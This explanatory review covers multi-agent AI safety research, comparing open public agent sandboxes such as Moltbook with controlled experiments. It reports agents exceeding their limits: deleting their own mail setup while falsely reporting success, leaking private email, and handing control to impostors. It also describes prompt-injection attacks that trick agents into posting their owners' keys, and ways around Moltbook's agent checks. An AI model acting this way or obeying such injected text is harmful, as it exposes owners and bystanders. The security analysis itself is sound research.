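# Open public sandboxes and controlled experiments in multi-agent AI safety research, and the governance of agents run by participants

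## The two ways of running a society of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that gives it memory and tools and lets it act repeatedly without a new human command. Since at least 2023, researchers have put groups of agents into shared online environments, including simulated towns, discussion forums and group chats, to see how they behave together. Some of these environments are open to members of the public, who bring their own agents and continue to direct them. In others, the researchers choose every agent and can rerun the experiment from the start. AI safety researchers use both, and the choice affects what a study can show and who is accountable for an agent that causes harm.

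### Agents, worlds, hosts and owners

An agent acts in a loop. *How the AI Village works*, by Binksmith, describes the loop for AI Village, a long-running group of agents operated by a charity called the AI Digest. The software sends the language model a prompt containing a description of its situation, a menu of tools, the notes it wrote earlier and the latest events. The model picks a tool, such as one that clicks a point on the screen or posts in the group chat. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt, and the loop repeats indefinitely. Every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what to keep, and those notes go into its later prompts. An agent's actions therefore depend on its model and its instructions, and also on what other agents have recently written to it.

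A world is one running instance of a shared environment, together with its agents. The host is the person or organisation that runs the world and can change its rules. An owner is a person outside the host who brings an agent into the world, chooses its model and instructions, and can steer it. Steering means giving the agent any goal, prompt or direct command after it has entered. A participant-run agent is one that an owner brings and the host does not configure, whether it runs on the owner's computer or the host's. A bystander is someone the agents affect who owns no agent and never agreed to take part, such as a stranger who receives an agent's email.

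### Why safety researchers study groups

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) points out that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. In it, the company and its partners offer up to $10 million for research on how large populations of agents behave. The worry behind such research is that an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently among other agents.

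De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, give a clear demonstration. They simulated groups of 50 agents, all using the same model, each holding one of two opposed opinions. At every step their program picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked which side it supported. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt told them to agree. Let *m* be the balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone on the second side) to +1 (everyone on the first). Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent picked the first side almost always followed the same curve:

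P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here *h* is the model's own leaning and β is the strength of its pull toward the majority. Suppose β = 2 and *h* = 0.1. In an evenly split group, the agent picks the first side about 60% of the time. In a group where nine in ten agents have picked the second side (*m* = −0.8), it picks the first side about 6% of the time. The same probabilities apply to every agent, so the group tends to stay with the second side even though all its members lean toward the first.

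This happened with Google's Gemma 3 27B model and the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the agents consistently moved to the first position. When 45 of the 50 started on the second, almost every run ended there. The researchers also added 35 agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them, and the group kept the opinion those agents had pushed it towards. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, however, the same model returned to renewables from every starting point, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender pair. "Misalignment" here means that a group ends up opposed to the position it would reach from an even start. The position it ends up with need not be harmful.

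Interaction can also produce a preference that no single agent had. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents meet in random pairs and choose one of two words, with points for a match. In groups of 24, weak individual preferences grew stronger, neutral agents settled on one word more often than the other, and some groups agreed on the word their members had initially disfavoured. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more. To study populations in the thousands, the researchers simulated agents using response probabilities extracted from the models, after checking that the simulations matched runs with the models themselves.

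Both experiments are very simple, with identical agents that choose between two options and have no tools or owners. They show that a test of one agent cannot settle how a group of them will behave, but not how often this matters where agents have email accounts and money. However, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in a much more complex simulation also behaved differently when their neighbours ran on other models.

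### Four separate choices

A society of AI agents can be open in some ways and controlled in others, because its host makes four decisions and none of them determines the others.

The host of a world can select every agent itself or let outside owners bring their own. The second arrangement is called open mode.

Someone must also configure the agents by choosing the model, writing the instructions, and deciding on memory and tools. In an open world, owners often do this, but a host can also let the public in and build every agent itself, leaving owners to supply only a personality and an occasional command.

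Societies of agents also differ in permeability, which is how easily actions, money and information pass between the agents' environment and the outside. Permeability is low in a simulated town where agents can only walk around and talk. It is high when agents have web browsers and email, even if the host selected them carefully.

The remaining choice is whether to make the run repeatable, so that anyone can restore the same starting state and either change nothing or make one planned change. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run will differ from the first. Researchers measure how much results vary by chance using replicates, which are further runs under the same condition. De Marzo and colleagues ran 25 for each starting balance between the two sides. When 35 of the 50 agents began on the side that the model did not favour, some runs ended on one side and some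 on the other, so a single run would have shown only one of the two outcomes.

A world is in controlled mode when the researchers set the population, the starting state and the planned changes, and can repeat the run. The definitions of controlled and open mode don't include permeability.

Emergence World, a platform from the company Emergence AI, shows that choosing the agents and controlling their environment are separate choices. Its researchers chose all the agents and gave them roles such as scientist or conflict mediator, but the agents also received live New York weather, news and internet access. A rainstorm or a breaking story could change what the agents did, and researchers cannot reproduce such events for a second run. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenter does not fully control the environment when these live signals are on, and their platform lets researchers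 switch them off when they want repeatable conditions.

### Permeability and "Virtual Agent Economies"

The notion of permeability comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about "sandbox economies", its term for linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. The paper classifies these economies by their origin and by how permeable their boundary is. People may build such an economy intentionally, perhaps for safe experiments, or it may emerge because many people have adopted agents. Its boundary is permeable to the extent that events inside can influence the outside and vice versa.

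Any combination is possible. An experimental market with no link to real money would be intentional and impermeable. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for the opposite, an unplanned economy with a very porous boundary. At the extreme, AI agents would simply participate in the existing human economy. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. A similar failure in a permeable agent economy could spread to the human economy.

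Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless, since its value lies in what it does for people outside. They look instead for partial insulation, such as a currency that only agents use, with some human oversight wherever it is converted into ordinary money. They add that no single actor controls how permeable the boundary is, because that depends on the combined choices of many people.

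That last point also applies to research worlds. All seven platforms described below are intentional, so they do not differ in origin. But in an open world nobody designs the mix of agents that joins, and the host controls only part of the boundary. The host can restrict what an agent does inside the world, but an agent that runs on its owner's computer may also have files, accounts and other tools that the host never sees.

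### Seven platforms

Histories of AI agent societies usually start with Smallville, a simulated town in the style of the game *The Sims* that Park, Morris and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023). The researchers wrote a paragraph about each of 25 characters, giving an occupation and relationships, and connected them to the model behind ChatGPT. Their software stored each agent's experiences as text, retrieved the relevant ones, drew general conclusions from them and used these to plan the agent's day. Users could watch and intervene. In the best-known episode, a user gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days agents passed on invitations and came to the party. Park and colleagues wanted to create believable characters for games, training and the design of social software, and safety researchers later adopted the format.

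AI Village, which has no fictional town, started on 1 April 2025 with four agents. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich counts 27, running eight hours a day. The host adds new models from the leading developers, gives each agent a computer, a Google account and a GitHub account, and sets the group a goal such as organising an event or selling merchandise. Outside agents cannot join, but those in the village browse the internet and read incoming email. They need the host's approval before contacting a person who has not written to them first.

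Until August 2025, any viewer could write in the Village agents' group chat. Some viewers helped agents that were stuck, while others trolled them or sent them on random quests. The host closed the chat once the models could manage alone, so that any strategy would be the agents' own. Binksmith says the strategies are "probably" their own, since suggestions still arrive through the web and by email. The Village fits neither mode, because the host picks every agent but there is a single continuous run in contact with the real internet. Kozobarich compares it to a field site.

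Fan, Zhang and colleagues opened AIvilization to the public (*AIvilization v0*, 2026). Users provide a short role description and can later issue long-term goals or brief commands, while the host's own software does the planning and runs the in-world economy.

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a forum where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). Owners connect an assistant they already use by sending it a link to a file of instructions, as the software developer Willison documented on a blog.

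Agentstown is a persistent town made of blocks, where agents forage, mine and trade. Its founder, Ferreira, writes in *Why Agentstown exists* that each agent runs on whatever AI its owner chose. The town's own launcher gives an agent only the town's tools. Agentstown has also let owners paste a prompt into any AI that can make web requests, and those owners decide what else the AI can access.

Agent Village, which is unrelated to AI Village, took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in California. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, attendees with a verified identity could claim a hosted personal agent or connect their own, and the agents dealt with a real calendar, real introductions and a real community fund.

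The table places these six and Emergence World by the four choices.

| Platform | Who admits agents | Who configures them | Permeability | Can the run be repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Researchers choose all | Researchers; users can intervene | Low: a closed game world | In principle, from public code |
| AIvilization | Host, open to the public | Host builds the agent; user adds a role and steers | Low: in-world actions, plus user commands | Not the public world; the team ran separate controlled tests |
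| Moltbook | Host, open to owners | Owner | High: a public forum, with agents that keep their other tools | No |
| Agentstown | Host, open to owners without sign-up | Owner | Varies with how the owner connects | Not the public world |
| AI Village | Host chooses all | Host | High: web and email, with approval for outreach | No, one continuous run |
| Agent Village | Host, open to verified attendees | Host's standard agent or the attendee's own | High: real events, people and money | No |
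| Emergence World | Researchers choose all | Researchers | High with live signals on, lower with them off | Yes, with live signals off |

Who admits the agents does not determine how far they can act outside their world. AI Village has the strictest possible admission rule but sends its agents onto the open internet, whereas AIvilization is open to the public and keeps the agents' actions inside the game.

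### What each mode promises

Supporters of open worlds say they offer realism and variety. The agents' owners bring models, instructions and purposes that a research team would not have thought of, and some of them care about the outcome. Before Agent Village began, the organisers at Edge Esmeralda (2026) made this argument against earlier simulations, none of which had agents tied to particular people who would live together for a month and face the consequences.

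*Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that closed environments with predefined tasks cannot capture the complexity of real societies, and that researchers should welcome unpredictability. However, it proposes a simulation in which agents and environment keep changing each other, and a host could build one without admitting outsiders. The argument therefore supports long-running, changeable worlds more directly than public ones.

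Controlled experiments should let researchers attribute a result to its cause and repeat the experiment. De Marzo and colleagues changed only the starting balance of opinion, so they could trace a consistent difference in the outcome to that change, and their replicates showed how much the outcome varied by chance. If an agent in an open world does something odd, the cause may be its model, a command from its owner an hour earlier, a message from another agent, or a person posing as an agent. The host's event log, which records in time order what happened and who caused it, may not be enough to tell these apart. The drawback of a controlled experiment is that its world contains only what its designers put there.

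Funders want the strengths of both modes. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, part of the call that Google DeepMind announced, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for environments that other researchers can reproduce, with a principled account of when their results hold in real deployments. Neither mode guarantees its strengths, since an open world is only as varied as the owners who join it, and an experiment supports firm attribution only if its researchers run enough replicates and keep outside influences out.

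## What goes wrong when outside users bring their own agents

Participant-run agents can harm their own owners, other agents and those agents' owners, bystanders, and the community that shares the world. One incident can harm several of these groups. For example, if a hostile post leads an agent to publish its owner's inbox, the leak harms the owner and everyone who wrote to them.

Most of the evidence comes from Agent Village, Moltbook's first weeks, and a laboratory exercise in February 2026. In much of it, the problem starts when an agent reads something a stranger wrote.

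### How a post becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as information but that a stranger wrote to make the agent follow their instructions. It works because nothing in the prompt reliably marks which words come from the owner and which from a stranger. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) therefore describes prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems, not a bug that developers can fix. Models often refuse injected instructions, and one agent in the same study refused more than 14 variants of an attack that used fake system commands. But a refusal depends on how the model judges the wording, so a different wording may succeed.

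An agent on a forum faces this risk all day, rather than once, as when someone asks it to summarise a document. Many Moltbook agents use OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging apps. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes and gives it a checklist. When an agent joins Moltbook, the site instructs it to add an item to that checklist for downloading a file from Moltbook's server and following it. The file directs the agent to the feed, where it reads posts and may reply. The owner need not be present for any of this.

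This arrangement lets Moltbook redirect all its agents by editing one file. Around 1 March 2026, Moltbook added an instruction not to post merely because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48%, although they had only four days of data after the change. Anyone who took over the server would gain the same influence. Every owner has a weaker form of it, because they can use the feed to put text in front of other people's agents.

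Even a small share of malicious posts matters when agents visit often. By one count described below, 1.48% of Moltbook posts were malicious. An agent that visits every 30 minutes and reads ten randomly chosen posts each time would read 480 posts a day, about seven of them malicious. Moltbook's feed does not choose posts at random, so the true number could be higher or lower.

An injected instruction can outlast the post that carried it. If the agent copies the instruction into its notes, it will appear again in later prompts. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes research in which an altered memory file kept an OpenClaw agent leaking data after the original text was gone.

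A hostile instruction can also spread, because one agent's output is another agent's input, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out. Suppose that *n* agents read each hostile post and a fraction *p* of them obey it and repeat it. Each post produces *n* × *p* new ones, and the instruction spreads if that product is above 1. With 100 readers per post, it spreads if more than 1% obey. The studies of Moltbook discussed here do not measure *p*.

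### Other agents and their owners

An owner can use an agent to steal other owners' access keys, the passwords that software uses to log in to services such as paid language models. The agent publishes a post that looks like an urgent system alert, and other agents read it on their next scheduled visit. If one of them complies, it copies its own owner's keys into a public reply, and the thief can use that person's accounts. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real Moltbook post of this kind. The AI security company 10a Labs also found posts that urged agents to install untrusted add-ons, run commands on their owners' computers, or send their traffic through a stranger's server, where the stranger could read every prompt.

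Several teams have counted hostile posts on Moltbook. The earliest and most quoted count comes from Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January 2026. They flagged 506 posts (2.6%) as containing instructions aimed at the agents reading them. The account they name as the main offender published 60 of these, almost all of them identical requests to upvote a post and follow an account.

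Their report is also the source of the claim, repeated by Bloomberg Opinion, that a single agent was responsible for 86% of the manipulation on Moltbook. Riegler and Gautam searched for patterns typical of psychological manipulation and found only 21 matches, 18 of them from one account. They counted these separately from the 506 injections. The sample also contained only about 1% of the 232,813 comments that Moltbook reported at the time, and this account was active mainly in comments. According to Riegler in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, people had instructed the most manipulative accounts to behave as they did, so the figure does not show an agent turning hostile by itself.

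Jiang and colleagues, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, collected 44,411 posts made before 1 February. Two researchers labelled a random sample of 381 by topic and on a five-level toxicity scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the same sample and matched the human labels 91.86% of the time. It then labelled the remaining posts, except for 35 that the team had to drop.

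*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) covers 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts from 28 January to 13 February. A language model labelled each post benign, toxic, manipulative or malicious. Specialists checked about 400 of the labels and disagreed most often about "manipulative", which 10a Labs thinks the model may have applied too widely. A cybersecurity expert also reviewed the posts labelled malicious.

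Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the CISPA scale to a larger collection, which included comments, by comparing each text with examples that already had labels.

| Label | 44,376 posts, to 31 January | 228,684 posts, to 13 February | 2.49 million posts and comments, to 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (insults, harassment) | 10.44% | 3.70% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative (covert pressure) | 6.71% | 12.88% | 17.3% |
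| Malicious (scams, theft, harmful commands) | 1.43% | 1.48% | 7.2% |

The first two samples have almost the same total, between 18% and 19%, but this is partly a coincidence. Of the 8,244 harmful posts in the CISPA sample, 4,995 appeared in a single hour on 31 January. That peak looks like the work of one person with a script. According to timings published by 10a Labs, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator published about 6,000 posts within that hour, nearly 5,000 of them in one minute and most with the same slogan about agents uniting. Jiang and colleagues instead compare the peak to a crowd losing its individual judgement, and busier hours were more harmful in general. The malicious share is about five times as large in the third sample, and the change of method, the later dates and the added comments could all have contributed.

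None of these figures measures how often agents were harmed. A hostile post does damage only if an agent reads it, the model follows it, and the agent has something valuable, such as a key or access to files. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure what happened to exposed agents. The abstract that Simula published with its report calls the manipulation techniques "both effective and scalable", although the researchers had counted attempts, not successes. Post counts can also overstate or understate the harm, since one operator can produce thousands of ineffective copies and a single well-aimed message can empty an account.

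Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *Agents in the Wild* by looking at replies. They used pattern matching to find attacks in nine days of Moltbook posts and comments, then sorted the responses. About 4.9% complied, 7.5% warned or reported, and 17.0% discussed the attack as a philosophical idea. These figures show only what the agents wrote, and an agent can claim to have done something without doing it, or obey without replying. The best evidence that Moltbook agents act on strangers' posts comes from Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, which reports a harmless test in which more than 1,000 agent endpoints responded.

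### The agent's own owner

Owners can expose themselves to attack before any stranger interacts with their agents, for example by installing a malicious add-on. Fortune (2026) reports that investigators found 14 fake add-ons on OpenClaw's sharing site within days. The add-ons posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them.

Owners also decide what an agent knows, and the agent may repeat it in public. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like access keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. Some may have been fake or expired, since the researchers matched the format and did not test the keys. (Security researchers found serious holes in Moltbook's own systems as well, which put owners at risk whatever their agents posted.)

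*Agents of Chaos* gives the most detailed account of how an agent can harm its owner. For two weeks in February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines. Four used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had lasting memory, email, file storage and Discord, and could run commands on their machines. Twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven main cases, nearly all of them failures by the agents, and five more in which the attack did not go as planned.

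In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher approved a more drastic step, Ash wiped its local mail setup and reported success. The owner could no longer use the agent's mail program, and the email was still on the provider's server.

Other researchers obtained private information by asking indirectly. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number that the team had planted in an email, but when a stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis forwarded it with the number included. When a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine.

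Impersonation did the most damage. The agent Ash recognised that a user was posing as its owner in a channel where it had already refused that user's requests. When the same user opened a new private conversation, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the user as its owner. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access.

Some of the damage was to the owner's bills and equipment. A researcher told two agents to answer each other, and they did so for about an hour. Other agents given routine monitoring requests started background programs with no stopping point. About ten emails with large attachments made one mail server stop working. In another case, with no attacker involved, replies from Kimi K2.5 broke off with an unexplained error when a researcher asked about Hong Kong politics. Owners are also subject to the restrictions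 of their model's provider, and may learn of them only when a task fails.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate a failure rate, and one can't be calculated from their results because they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They also adapted their attacks. In one test, a researcher persuaded Ash to store a link to a set of rules that the researcher could still edit. Ash refused to act on the planted rules about half the time, and the researcher reworded them after each refusal until Ash complied. A failure rate from that procedure would depend mostly on how long the researcher kept trying.

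Readers also can't use the study to rank the two models, because the agents using them had different owners, worked on different servers and faced different attacks. The team had also removed restrictions on tools and ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. An owner who follows that advice faces less risk from private messages, but the agent can still receive text from strangers if it joins a forum like Moltbook.

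### Bystanders

People who correspond with an owner become bystanders as soon as an agent can read the owner's email. The nine messages that Ash handed over contained the words of other people, who had no say in whether an agent should have access to them. An owner can revoke the agent's access or shut it down, but a bystander may not know that the agent exists.

Ash also posted an account of its first week on Discord and Moltbook, and named six researchers without their consent, though nobody had attacked it. It had been sending introductory emails to people in the laboratory, as the team had asked, and it used what it learned in the post. One of the six complained, with good reason, and was able to disable someone else's agent by pressing the complaint. Ash offered to remove his name, but he kept rejecting its offers and demanding more, until it had deleted all the researchers' names from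 its memory files and agreed to leave the server.

A hostile person can deliberately turn an agent against a bystander. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a named person, invented for the test, was planning violence, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, and failed only because its account happened to be suspended. If the person had been real, Ash would have defamed them before its owner knew.

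### The community

The flood on Moltbook harmed even people whose agents never obeyed it, because it filled the feed and agents that read it used computing time their owners might be paying for. Puppet agents, which one person runs under many names, do subtler damage by making one owner's wishes look like a popular movement. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of those they studied. Some of these agents may belong to unrelated owners who used the same template, but that does not easily explain one cryptocurrency message that appeared 2,411 times under 136 names.

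Voting is supposed to hide such material, but it barely did on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote.

Agent Village's participants, by contrast, were verified attendees who lived side by side and mostly wanted the experiment to work. Cosmos Institute, which helped run the village, counts 239 agents and 4,866 recorded messages to them over four weeks.

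Some agents still misrepresented their owners. One early tester praised the setup, then found that their agent had invented details about them. Other agents attributed made-up ideas to their owners. An ordinary chatbot's mistake would affect only its user, but the agents at Agent Village also spoke to other agents on their owners' behalf, so an error could mislead a neighbour and leave the owner to explain a view they had never held. Cosmos Institute does not report how often this happened.

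The agents also used up the credits that paid for their language models. This can happen without anyone misusing an agent. When an agent does one more search, its owner gets the whole benefit, but everyone who shares the pool of credits bears the cost. An agent that works hard for its owner will therefore tend to use too many credits. Economists call this a commons problem, and it gets worse as agents become more loyal to their owners.

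Residents' attention ran short in a similar way, because their agents could produce suggestions far faster than people could consider them. The matching service found 9,688 possible connections between residents, and the agents negotiated over them on their owners' behalf. Only 572 reached the people concerned. Both sides accepted 147 of those, about one in four, which led to a conversation. A successful negotiation between agents typically took about five seconds, while the two people took a median of 20 hours to agree.

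Ivan Vendrov, who kept notes on the opening week, described overflowing schedules and a talk after which four or five people asked to meet him. Those requests may not have come from agents, since residents already had more promising contacts than they could follow up. But that strengthens the organisers' concern, because the agents were adding introductions when residents already had plenty. Cosmos Institute concludes that "individual alignment" does not automatically produce collective alignment. Each agent can do what its owner wants and the group can still run out of money and free time.

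Agent Village shows that checking each agent for loyalty to its owner is not enough, because the agents would largely have passed that check. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether residents would have been better off without the agents.

### Which harms need a hostile owner, and which need an open world

Several of these harms need no malice, and several can occur in a world whose researchers chose every agent.

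| Harm | Does someone have to be hostile? | Can it happen in controlled mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Yes, an owner or an outsider | Yes, if researchers plant them or agents read outside text |
| Floods and puppet agents | Usually, though a faulty script can also cause a flood | Floods yes; puppets only if researchers create them |
| Leaked secrets, deleted files, runaway costs | No, but an attacker makes them more likely | Yes, with the researchers' own data and money at stake |
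| Exposure of bystanders | No | Only if agents hold outsiders' data or can reach the public |
| Invented facts | No | Yes |
| Views wrongly attributed to an owner | No | Only if agents represent real people |
| Exhausted credits | No | Yes |
| Too many introductions | No | Only if people take part |

*Agents of Chaos* is a useful test of the distinction because it was not an open world in the sense used here. The team chose the models and set up the agents, and the people who attacked them brought no agents of their own. There were still leaks, impersonation and harm to bystanders. High permeability made these possible, since strangers could write to the agents and the agents could act on real accounts. AI Village has some of the same exposure for the same reason.

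Open mode adds owners whom the host did not choose. Some may be hostile, and one person may run a hundred agents. Even honest owners put real inboxes, keys and reputations at risk. An agent that has been harmless may also become harmful if its owner gives it new instructions.

Keeping hostile owners out would have prevented the flood and many of the scams on Moltbook, but it would have done little for Agent Village, where the credits ran out even though the hosts had verified everyone.

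## Admitting agents: registration, proof of ownership and limits per owner

The host of an open world decides what owners must prove before their agents can act in it. Those checks affect how easily one person can bring in many agents, and whether the host can find that person if something goes wrong. Moltbook is the best-documented case, because outside researchers have studied its registration process and the ways around it.

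### How an agent joins Moltbook

The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) describes how Moltbook registers and verifies agents. A person tells an agent to read an instruction file on the site, and the agent follows it and sends a registration request. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the request needs no password or existing account, so anyone can send one. Moltbook replies with an access key, which the agent must attach to later requests, and a claim link for the owner. The owner opens the link, confirms an email address and posts a verification code on X. Moltbook then lists the agent as verified.

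Moltbook tests agents again when they try to post. Its test reverses the CAPTCHA, a puzzle many websites use that is meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on the site for a week and documented the test in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. Moltbook responds to a new post or comment with an arithmetic problem written in words and cluttered with stray symbols. The agent has to find the two numbers and the operation, then return the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. The post stays hidden until the agent answers correctly, and ten failures lead to suspension.

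*aCAPTCHA* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such tests. A language model can take in a dense passage almost at once, while a person reads about five tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a long, freshly written passage with a short time limit should stop an unaided person. Moltbook's test is much weaker because a person can probably solve its two-number sum by hand within the five-minute limit. The owner can also write a post personally and have a program pass the puzzle to a language model.

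The test can also reject genuine agents. Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0, one of its best-known accounts, for failing a challenge, according to *Autoreflection* (2026). The account had averaged a comment every two and a half minutes for eleven days, which strongly suggests automation. Moltbook later reinstated it as verified.

It is unclear whether the puzzle reduces spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after 25 February, when the puzzle appeared in the instruction file. The share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, and daily posts rose from about 12,000 to 32,000. But Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents in the same update, so the comparison can't isolate the puzzle's effect. Two-thirds of the later posts also still lacked a correct answer to the puzzle. If those posts stayed hidden, readers saw less spam than these figures suggest.

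On 1 October 2026, Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3%) were listed as verified and tied to a person. Exame cautions that these are the company's own figures and do not count active users.

### What "verified" means

Even for the 7.3%, Moltbook's checks establish less than the label suggests.

| Claim | Moltbook's evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Software is posting | A correct answer to the puzzle | A person may have written the post and used a program for the puzzle |
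| A person is behind the agent | A confirmed email address and a post on X | Software can operate both accounts, and the owner may have opened them only for this purpose |
| That person has only one agent | A one-agent policy that relies on X accounts | One person can open several X accounts |
| A particular model is running | None | The owner can name any model and switch to another later |
| The agent chose its own words | None | The owner may have dictated the post or set its subject in advance |

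The most quoted figure for agents per person comes from *Hacking Moltbook* by Wiz, a security company that saw Moltbook's database at the end of January 2026 because of the leak described below. Wiz counted about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per owner. That average is probably misleading, because anyone could register agents in a loop without ever claiming them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) identified 18,651 X accounts as the owners of 22,020 agents that had posted or commented, or about 1.2 agents per account.

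But one person can have several X accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 30.9% of the owner accounts had no followers, and another 6.7% had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automated account creation. Some of the accounts without followers may belong to people who rarely use X. However, 31% of the agents had names that came in batches, including 167 variations on "coalition_node", so some people were probably running many agents through many X accounts.

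The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 175,036 Moltbook agents and concludes that its data cannot show whether any given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or simply operated by one. Registration does not help researchers determine this, but they can estimate it from the timing of posts.

### Ten accounts and 37 voices

Exame collected Moltbook posts from four fixed times each day. In its sample from June to September, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts. In the weeks when Moltbook went viral, the ten most active accounts had written 6%.

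One way to express such concentration is the effective number of voices. If account *i* wrote a share *s*ᵢ of the posts, the effective number is

N = 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ²

Twenty accounts that write equally give N = 20. If one account writes nearly everything, N is close to 1, however many others exist.

If Exame's ten accounts each wrote 5.2% of the posts and a great many others wrote the remaining 48%, the ten would contribute 10 × 0.052² = 0.027 to the sum, and the others almost nothing because each one's share is tiny. N would then be 1/0.027, or about 37. This is an upper limit, since unequal shares among the ten would lower N. One account, neo_konsi_s2bw, actually wrote 1,251 of the 12,225 posts (10.2%), which lowers N to about 33 even if the other nine split the rest of the 52% evenly. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 2,800 voices for the viral period.

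A researcher might use the posts to estimate how often Moltbook agents support some position. If each account always took the same side, the variance of the estimate would be proportional to Σ *s*ᵢ², and the 12,225 posts would provide only as much information as 37 independent ones. Real accounts are less consistent, so the true loss is smaller, but treating every post as independent would make the estimate look far too precise.

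The calculation also assumes that each account has a different owner. If one person owned all ten, the accounts' 52% would count as a single share and N would fall to about 3.7. Exame does not identify the owners, so the true N could be anywhere between 3.7 and the original value.

An owner can get around a cap on each account by running more agents. Moltbook's public limit is one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. An account called "vina" averaged 410 posts a day, and Exame could not tell whether it had an exemption or Moltbook had stopped enforcing the rule. Even with perfect enforcement, someone with 100 agents could publish 4,800 posts a day. Since 8 February, Moltbook has also limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that average first-day activity fell by 88%, but owners still get another allowance with every agent they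 add. A host that wants to limit a person's influence needs one allowance per owner, shared among all of that owner's agents.

Researchers can make a similar correction afterwards by giving every owner the same total weight, so that each post by a prolific owner counts for less. They should usually report both the weighted result, which describes the population of owners, and the unweighted result, which describes what an agent reading the feed would encounter.

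However, per-owner caps and weights make false identities more valuable. If each owner counts equally, a person with 50 throwaway X accounts counts 50 times. These measures therefore work only if one person cannot easily pass the ownership check repeatedly.

### The leaked keys

Moltbook's founder had announced that AI wrote all of the site's code. On 31 January 2026, Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every browser. Publishing such a key is normal for this kind of database, as long as the site restricts which records a key holder can see. Moltbook had set no such restrictions, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database.

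Moltbook's exposed database contained access keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which included keys to OpenAI accounts. Each agent's record also held its claim token and verification code. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC, and at 23:29 Moltbook blocked access to the tables containing the keys and the owners' details. But visitors could still edit posts, which a researcher demonstrated by changing one. Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently.

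The leak made every identity check ineffective because Moltbook treats anyone who presents an agent's access key as that agent. The owner confirms an email address and posts on X only once, when claiming the agent, and after that Moltbook checks only the key. Someone who steals the key therefore gains the agent's verified status without controlling the owner's email or X account. Stricter registration, such as scanning every owner's passport, would not have helped if Moltbook had then issued the same kind of key.

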